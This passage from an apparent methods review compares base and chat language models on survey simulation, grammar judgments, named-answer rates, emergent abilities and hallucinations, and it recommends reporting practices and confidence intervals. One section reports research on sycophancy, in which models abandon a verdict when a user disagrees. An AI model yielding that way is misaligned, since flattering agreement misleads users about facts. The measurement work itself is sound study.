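The base models' individual replies matched the survey better than the chat models' in all three pairs, but the chat models gave better direct estimates in two. Even the base models did little better than an even split on this measure. Their advantage over the even split was clearer on a second measure, which treats a near miss on an ordered scale as a smaller error than a distant one, and they beat it there in 20 of 21 comparisons.

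The chat models did badly as survey participants because they kept giving similar replies. For each question, the overlap in word pairs between replies was 8 to 14 times as high as for the base models, even though the researchers had raised the chat models' sampling temperature to encourage variety. A named-answer rate wouldn't reveal this, since a model can name an answer every time and always name the same one.

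Leaving out unusable replies could have made the base models look more accurate than they are. Dropping a share $u$ of the replies can change the total variation distance by at most $u$. For Qwen3-14B, where about 18% of the base replies were unusable, the base model's error could have been at most 0.443 with every reply included, which is still below the chat model's 0.458. In this worst case, the base model also has the lower error for Olmo-3-32B, but not for Olmo-3-7B. This calculation assumes that the judge could use all the chat models' replies, because the published usable shares cover only the base models.

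### From first tokens to open replies

Grief-Albert and colleagues also read the probabilities of the option letters for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The prompt for base models ended with "My choice is Letter:", while the prompt for chat models described the model as a survey participant. They chose the wording that put the most probability on the permitted letters, without checking which wording best matched the survey.

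By this reading too, the base model was closer to the survey than the chat model at every size. But the base models' results were best at 8 billion parameters, and at 14 billion the error rose to about the level of an even split. The researchers suspected that the largest model had a stronger preference for options in certain positions. They therefore moved to open replies, which contain no options to prefer and also produce text that someone can check. (For chat models, first-token readings have the further problem that they often disagree with the written answer.)

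The 14-billion-parameter base model looked much better when judged by its open replies than by its first-token probabilities. On the measure that allows for near misses, its open replies had an error of 0.457, compared with 0.582 for an even split. An evaluator with only the first-token results might have concluded that the model had learned little about public opinion. The main study used open replies only for the largest of these Qwen3 models, so it doesn't show whether open replies would also remove the decline between 8 and 14 billion parameters. Choosing a prompt for its high option mass didn't prevent the problem with the first-token results, because a model can put all its probability on the permitted letters and still favour one because of its position.

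### The same text for both models

Of these studies, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026, preprint) comes closest to the crossed design. It measures whether a model gives up a verdict when the user disagrees, using 741 saved versions of 30 models, from early base training to the released model.

In each trial, the researchers put a verdict such as "FINAL: wrong" in the model's first reply, regardless of what the model would have written. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark, and asked for a final verdict. Because the researchers supplied the first verdict, they could compare base and chat models without leaving out trials where the base model would have given no first answer.

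Huang and Cai gave most versions the same plain text with "User" and "Assistant" labels, and also tested many of them with the released model's chat template. The next table covers 240 factual claims. Each figure is the average increase in the probability of abandoning the planted verdict when the user disagrees, compared with the neutral remark.

| Chat model | Plain labels, base | Plain labels, chat | Chat template, base | Chat template, chat |
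|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| OLMo-3 32B Instruct | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Tülu-3 70B | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Hermes-3 70B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

Chat training reduced yielding in Tülu-3 with both formats. For OLMo-3 32B and Hermes-3, the chat model yielded less than its base with plain labels but more with the template. These differences are only 3 to 6 points, so some of the reversals may be noise. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo chat model yielded more than its base with both formats, by 11 points with plain labels and 23 with the template. Nearly all of the increase from 11 to 23 is because the base model yielded much less when the text contained the template.

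A shared prompt is useful only if both models can follow it, so Huang and Cai checked whether each version could tell stories with clearly wrong behaviour from stories with clearly acceptable behaviour. Early versions of OLMo-3 failed this check with the chat template, so their yielding scores in that format are weak evidence of how they respond to pressure.

The researchers read the second verdict by comparing the probabilities of the two permitted words after "FINAL:", rescaled to sum to one. For 79 of the versions, they also sampled written replies, usually 21 per trial, and looked for a verdict in each.

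For six versions partway through chat training, 88% to 95% of the written replies to the factual claims contained a readable verdict. The correlation across claims between the effects of disagreement in the two readings varied far more, from 0.42 to 0.92. Between two stages of Tülu-3 8B's training, this correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.75, while the share of readable replies rose only from 91% to 95%. The two lowest correlations came from reasoning models that had to reply after an empty reasoning block. The researchers drew only 11 replies from these models, which makes the estimates noisier.

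Written verdicts can therefore be common without matching the probabilities claim by claim. They can also be scarce even when the probability reading always produces a verdict. Meta's instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave a readable verdict in fewer than 60% of its replies to the factual claims. Huang and Cai add that the readings agree less well for some base models and intermediate versions. This limits comparisons with base models, because the probability reading is most attractive where written replies are hardest to use.

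### Scoring sentences and asking about them

A base model's advantage can almost disappear when the evaluator asks a question instead of reading probabilities. In the preprint *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) tested this in 101 languages, using 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, such as "Many details remain" and "Many details remains".

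In direct scoring, a model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In the other test, the researchers asked which sentence was correct and told the model to answer only with 1 or 2. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model in each family, averaged over languages. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Scored, base | Scored, chat | Asked, base | Asked, chat |
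|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.2% | 79.5% | 73.2% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.6% | 76.1% | 84.4% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9% | 79.2% | 54.5% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.4% | 78.1% | 71.4% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 83.5% | 82.4% | 81.9% | 80.5% |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 76.7% | 74.6% | 55.0% | 54.8% |
| Average | 81.9% | 78.3% | 70.1% | 69.6% |

Every base model beat its chat version in direct scoring, by 3.5 points on average. When the researchers asked the models the question, the average lead fell to 0.5 points, and two chat models scored higher than their base versions. Llama and TinyAya did little better than chance when asked, although both were right about three-quarters of the time or more in direct scoring.

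The chat models' lower grammar scores could come from their chat training, their chat templates or both. Chen and Jumelet followed each model's usual format, scoring the base models on plain sentences but putting the chat models' sentences inside chat templates. Adding a short introduction that named the language raised the average scores of both kinds of model but left the gap at about 3.4 points. Only the chat models' text included a template in this test too. No run gave both kinds of model the same plain text, which would help separate the effect of training from that of the template.

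The grammar and opinion studies nevertheless agree that base models do best when the evaluator uses their probabilities for ordinary text or samples such text from them, and that chat models tend to catch up or take the lead when the task requires following an instruction. The LALA questions require following an instruction. But this doesn't always take chat training. The base version of Gemma 4 was only about one point less accurate when the researchers asked it to choose a sentence than in direct scoring. The chat version was more accurate when asked, much as the earlier preprint on emphasis in sentences found for larger Gemma 4 models.

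The gap between asking and direct scoring was also smaller in larger models. In the seven languages with the most web text, the base version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters was 47 points less accurate when asked than in direct scoring. Its accuracy when asked was therefore at most 53%, which is close to chance. The gap shrank to 7 points at 27 billion parameters. For the chat versions, it shrank from 23 points to 4. An evaluator who only asked questions would overestimate how much the base models' grammar improved with size, because much of the gain came from getting better at answering the question.

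Comparing averages also hides how many individual results changed. For Gemma 4 31B in direct scoring, Chen and Jumelet found that the base and chat versions were both right on 78.2% of the sentence pairs and both wrong on 4.5%. Only the base version was right on 14.5%, and only the chat version on 2.9%. The chat version's accuracy was therefore 11.6 points lower, although the result changed on 17.4% of the pairs. The pairs that only the base version got right were mostly ones where its preference for the correct sentence was relatively weak.

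## Reporting the named-answer rate at each model size

A larger model can score higher because it knows more answers or because it names an answer more often. Its overall accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly, is its named-answer rate multiplied by its accuracy on the questions where it names an answer.

Suppose a small model names an answer to 40% of the questions and a large one to 90%, and each is right half the time when it names one. Overall accuracy rises from 20% to 45%, entirely because the large model names more answers. A chart of accuracy against size would show this increase but not its cause.

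### What the unnamed answers could hide

The small model left 60% of the questions without a named answer. If the evaluator forced it to answer them, it might get all of them right or none. Let $n$ be the named-answer rate and $a$ the accuracy when named. The accuracy $F$ that the model would have if it answered every question then lies between

$$na \;\le\; F \;\le\; na + (1 - n)$$

If both models had to answer every question, the small one could get anywhere from 20% to 80% right and the large one from 45% to 55%. These ranges overlap, so the free replies alone can't show which model would get more right.

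The bounds assume that forcing leaves the named answers unchanged. This assumption can fail, for example, if an answer stem stops the model from writing out its working. The evaluator can check it by comparing free and forced answers on the questions where the free reply named an answer. If forcing changes the answer on 3% of all questions, each bound can move by up to three points, so the small model's range becomes 17% to 83%.

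The named-answer rate and the accuracy of named answers often both change with model size. If the large model were right on 60% of its named answers, its overall accuracy would be 54%, or 34 points above the small model's. If we raise the named-answer rate first and the accuracy of named answers second, the first change adds 25 points and the second adds 9. In the opposite order, the named-answer rate adds 30 points and the accuracy of named answers adds 4. Neither order is more correct, so publishing both factors is safer than publishing a single figure for how much of the gain came from naming more answers.

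### Tests that are harder for small models

The format of a test may also lower the scores of small models more than those of large ones. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) takes this idea from developmental psychology. A child may have the ability that a test is meant to measure but fail because of the test's "task demands", such as understanding the question.

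The study tested 13 base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For number patterns and trick problems with a tempting wrong answer, it compared having the model write an answer with a forced choice, which took the listed answer the model gave the highest probability. For predicting the last word of a passage and choosing the grammatical sentence of a pair, it compared asking the model a question with reading the probability the model gave the text.

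They measured the gap between the two methods in log odds, $\log \frac{a}{1-a}$ for an accuracy $a$, except on word prediction, where they compared log-probabilities. In log odds, the gap between 95% and 98% is about as large as the gap between 60% and 80%. On all four tasks, the gap between the methods tended to shrink as models grew, and this trend was statistically significant on all but the trick problems. In the Pythia family, however, the gap stayed roughly constant. Saved versions of OLMo 7B from different points in its training showed a similar pattern on the two tasks tested, with the less demanding method revealing the ability earlier.

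Guessing could produce part of this result. Suppose a weak model can write the answer to 1% of the problems and a strong one to 90%, and each guesses on the rest when given four answers to choose from. Their forced-choice scores would be about 26% and 92.5%. The gap in log odds between the written and forced-choice scores would be 3.5 for the weak model and 0.3 for the strong one, even though the written test handicapped neither.

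This objection doesn't apply to word prediction or grammar, where both methods give the same credit for guessing. The grammar result is only just significant ($p = 0.046$), and the Pythia and OLMo models did little better than chance when asked. But the gap also shrank with model size in Chen and Jumelet's later grammar results for Gemma 3.

### Scores that turn gradual gains into jumps

The formula for a score can make a gradual improvement look sudden. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$, and the tokens are independent, it gets all $L$ tokens right with probability $p^L$. For a five-token answer, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises exact-match accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%. Over the same steps, the expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

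*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses this argument against claims that large models suddenly acquire "emergent" abilities that small ones lack. When GPT-3 models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, exact-match accuracy seemed to jump with size, but a score based on the number of wrong tokens improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models got some answers exactly right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, over 92% of the claimed jumps came from two all-or-nothing scores: exact match, and whether the correct option had the highest probability.

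A named-answer rate also counts each reply as either naming an answer or not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical preprint, describes how a steadily rising score can produce a sudden change when it crosses a threshold. If the probability that a model opens with the answer rises from 0.45 to 0.55, while the probability that it opens with a refusal falls from 0.55 to 0.45, greedy decoding would switch from always refusing to always answering, whereas sampling would show a rise of only ten percentage points. Different questions usually cross the threshold at different model sizes, which smooths the curve, but a tendency that affects every reply can make them all cross at the same size.

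Later studies dispute that the choice of score explains every jump. On MMLU and C-Eval, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found sudden gains even in the probability of the correct answer and in the Brier score. These gains began once the model's error in predicting its training text fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), a preprint, compared models trained with different random seeds to add numbers. Their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous score, so thresholds in the scoring can't fully explain the jumps.

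The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, also a preprint, objects to how Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo identified jumps in BIG-Bench. Their formula divides the total change in score by a typical change between neighbouring model sizes. For four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result is only 8.5, below the threshold for a jump, even though the last step is 70 points.

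Continuous scores were also less predictable than the 2023 argument suggests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the score on each question followed compute, the amount of calculation used in training. On the science questions of ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. Rescaling over the permitted answers reduced that share to 40%. Converting the result into a Brier score didn't help, and converting it into accuracy weakened the correlation further.

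The researchers attribute the drop in correlation to the wrong options, whose probabilities also change with compute. But the strong correlation before rescaling doesn't necessarily show that knowledge grows steadily. If larger models put more probability on every permitted answer, the correct one becomes more probable even if its share of their combined probability stays the same.

### Training compute and base-model scores

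Base models' scores may rise less consistently with compute than those of models with further training. In the preprint *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed thousands of models on six benchmarks. Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than ones trained with less, while the best scores of models with further training rose much more consistently.

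The researchers compared individual base-model scores with a curve fitted to the 98th percentile of the further-trained models, so the two aren't directly comparable. Their formula doesn't allow the curve to fall, and the best results from many models would also vary less than individual scores do.

The differences between benchmarks are easier to interpret. Base models were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on hard mathematics problems and on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Further training may have improved the models' mathematics or made them more likely to give a usable answer. Reporting each model's named-answer rate would help separate these explanations.

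### Errors with probability on the correct answer

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, a 2026 preprint by Yeom, Sok and colleagues, examines whether models that answer wrongly had the correct answer available. They tested base and chat versions of Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 3,000 short questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. A reply counted as wrong if it contained none of the accepted forms of the answer.

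Before each reply, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the first tokens with which an accepted form, or alias, could begin. If $S$ is the set of those tokens, the alias probability is

$$P_{\text{alias}} = \sum_{t \in S} P(t \mid q)$$

This is the option mass of the correct answer alone. In their example, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. "Saint" has a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, and the total for all aliases is 0.501. But greedy decoding picks "Mos", the start of "Moscow", because its probability of 0.312 is higher than that of any single alias token.

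Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the alias probability is at least 0.2. The table gives their counts for the chat models. The last two columns are recalculated from those counts.

| Chat model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Share of wrong answers | Share of all 3,000 questions | Share of questions with alias probability of at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
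| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 | 16% | 15.1% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2,671 | 466 | 17% | 15.5% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2,262 | 589 | 26% | 19.6% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 667 | 32% | 22.2% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 | 41% | 25.9% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 | 16% | 13.4% | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,054 | 577 | 28% | 19.2% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 657 | 33% | 21.9% | 41% |
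| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 | 47% | 26.0% | 38% |

Commitment failures rise from 16% to 47% of wrong answers as models get larger. Part of this rise occurs because larger models give fewer wrong answers, which makes the denominator smaller. As a share of all questions, commitment failures still rise, but less steeply.

The trend reverses in the last column. If an alias probability of 0.2 counts as knowing, the larger models mostly misfire on a smaller share of what they know, although the preprint concludes that they "misfire more often on what they know". The larger models have more commitment failures in total because they reach that threshold on many more questions.

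It is also doubtful that a probability of 0.2 on the first tokens amounts to knowing the answer. In about 80% of the commitment failures, the model's first token matched an alias and the answer went wrong later. If the correct answer is Adam Smith, all the probability on "Adam" counts towards it, even when the model goes on to write "Adam Levine". Suppose "Adam" has a probability of 0.6 and "Smith" follows it a tenth of the time. The alias probability is then 0.6, but the probability of the correct answer is 0.06. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. Scoring complete aliases instead of first tokens would remove it.

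They also checked whether the second token matched an alias. From the smallest to the largest Qwen model, the number of errors that matched on at least two tokens rose from about 164 to 510, while the number that matched only on the first fell from about 208 to 152. The Llama models changed in the same way. Most of the growth in commitment failures therefore comes from replies that begin like the correct answer for at least two tokens.

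Some of these replies may be correct. The stated rule would reject "Kennedy Airport", for example, if the list of accepted answers had only "Kennedy International Airport". The preprint's examples also include "George Washington Carver" where the answer is George Washington, but the rule would mark that reply as correct because it contains the accepted answer. The preprint gives no length limit, so some replies may have been cut off partway through the answer. People would need to read a sample to find out how many of these errors are real.

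Cases in which the model's first token matched no alias are better evidence that it had the answer but chose another. They rose with model size, from 2.7% to 3.8% of all questions for Qwen and from 2.8% to 5.7% for Llama, but did not increase from the 8- or 9-billion-parameter models to the largest ones. Splitting the probability between aliases, such as "Saint" and "St", explains few of these cases in large chat models. Adding up the aliases' probabilities before choosing an answer corrected only 2.4% of them for the largest Llama chat model and 1.8% for the largest Qwen chat model.

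In these cases, the average probability of the wrong first token rose with size in the chat models, from 0.31 to 0.57 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama. It stayed near 0.3 in the base models. This supports the preprint's narrower claim that large chat models can be more confident in a wrong choice.

The base-model results are harder to use. The 2- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen base models began their output with line breaks at least 93% of the time, so the researchers read the probabilities before an answer was likely to appear. Commitment failures made up only 1% and 2% of these models' wrong answers, which mostly reflects where the probabilities were read. For the Llama base models, the rate rose from 18% to 40% with size.

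Comparisons between base and chat models also depend on the threshold. The largest Llama base model has a slightly higher rate than its chat version at a threshold of 0.1 (55.7% against 53.6%), but a much lower one at 0.4 (20.2% against 37.4%). The rate rises with model size at every threshold tested. However, the largest Qwen model comes from an older generation than the others, so not all of the differences are due to size.

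### One row for each size, model type and reading

An evaluator can avoid many of these ambiguities by publishing the counts behind each score. The table below is an example for two chat models, with invented results for 1,000 factual questions and 200 control questions. A full table would follow the crossed design and include the same rows for the base models.

| Size and type | Reading | Asked | Named | Of these, hedged | Refused | Unreadable | Other | Correct | Controls named | Median option mass | Prompt | Length limit |
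|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B chat | Free reply | 1,000 | 400 | 30 | 250 | 50 | 300 | 200 | 4% | n/a | Template | 500 tokens |
| 1B chat | Forced answer | 1,000 | 980 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 320 | 95% | n/a | Template and stem | 20 tokens |
| 1B chat | Token probabilities | 1,000 | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | 380 | n/a | 0.62 | Template and stem | None written |
| 70B chat | Free reply | 1,000 | 900 | 60 | 60 | 5 | 35 | 450 | 12% | n/a | Template | 500 tokens |
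| 70B chat | Forced answer | 1,000 | 995 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 490 | 96% | n/a | Template and stem | 20 tokens |
| 70B chat | Token probabilities | 1,000 | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | 590 | n/a | 0.97 | Template and stem | None written |

"Other" covers replies that name several answers, go off task or stop at the length limit. Including that column makes the named, refused, unreadable and other replies add up to the number asked, so readers can check that none are missing. The exact prompts, stems and candidate lists belong in an appendix, because readers can't repeat the test from a word like "template" alone.

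The large model leads the small one by 25 points in free replies and by 17 points with forced answers, so some of the free-reply gap comes from questions the small model left unanswered. But the forced answers include guesses, since both models named an answer to nearly all the control questions. The token-probability scores aren't directly comparable with either, because the evaluator supplied four candidates and guessing among them would score 25%.

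### Intervals for small counts

Each rate needs a confidence interval, especially when the count is close to zero. The usual textbook interval, the observed rate $\hat{p}$ plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, fails for such counts. If a model names an answer to none of 60 questions, that interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the model might still name an answer to other questions.

The Wilson interval avoids this. For $x$ successes in $m$ questions, with $\hat{p} = x/m$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are

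$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2m} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{m} + \dfrac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{m}}$$

If a model answers 0 of $m = 60$ questions, the upper limit on its answer rate is $z^2/(m + z^2)$, or about 6%. A small model that seems unable to answer may therefore answer up to one question in 17, and a larger test could reveal this, as it did for GPT-3's arithmetic.

Accuracy when named has a smaller denominator than the named-answer rate, so its interval is wider. The small model in the table was right on 200 of its 400 named answers (interval 45.1% to 54.9%), and the large model on 450 of 900 (46.7% to 53.3%). Both observed rates are 50%, but the true rates could still differ by several points.

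### Comparing models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, a paired comparison is usually more precise than a comparison of their overall rates. Suppose one model gets 450 out of 1,000 questions right and the other gets 470. A test that treats these as results from separate sets of questions gives a *p*-value of about 0.37. But suppose the models differ on only 60 questions, with the first right on 20 and the second right on 40. If the models were equally good, we would expect each to be right on about 30 of them. McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which the models differ, gives a *p*-value of about 0.01. The same test works for named-answer rates, with "named an answer" in place of "right".

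Accuracy when named is harder to compare across model sizes, because the models may name answers to different questions. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions. The small model answers 40 of the easy questions and none of the hard ones, and gets 32 right, or 80%. The large model answers all the easy questions and gets 45 right, then answers 40 of the hard ones and gets 12 right. Its accuracy when named is 57 out of 90, or 63%, even though it got 90% of the easy questions right. Comparing the models only on questions that both answered removes this effect, but the evaluator should also report how many questions that leaves out.

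### Repeated replies and training runs

Repeated replies to one question aren't independent. If a model answers 100 questions 20 times each and names an answer in 800 of the 2,000 replies, treating every reply as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 42%. But if the model either names an answer every time or never does on a given question, there are only 100 independent results, and the interval should be about 31% to 50%.

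Resampling by question gives a suitable interval without having to estimate how similar the replies are. A program draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all 20 replies to each question drawn. It calculates the named-answer rate, repeats the process several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To compare two model sizes, it uses the same draw of questions for both and records the difference in their rates each time. If several questions are rewordings of one another, the program should draw them as a group.

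Resampling can't produce a useful interval when no reply names an answer, because every resample gives a rate of zero. The evaluator can use the Wilson interval instead, with $m$ as the number of questions rather than the number of replies.

These intervals cover only uncertainty about the questions and replies. Most developers release one model of each size, and the addition experiments in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* suggest that retraining with a different random seed could give a very different result. A sharp rise between two sizes is therefore more convincing if it also appears in other model families, or in several training runs at each size.
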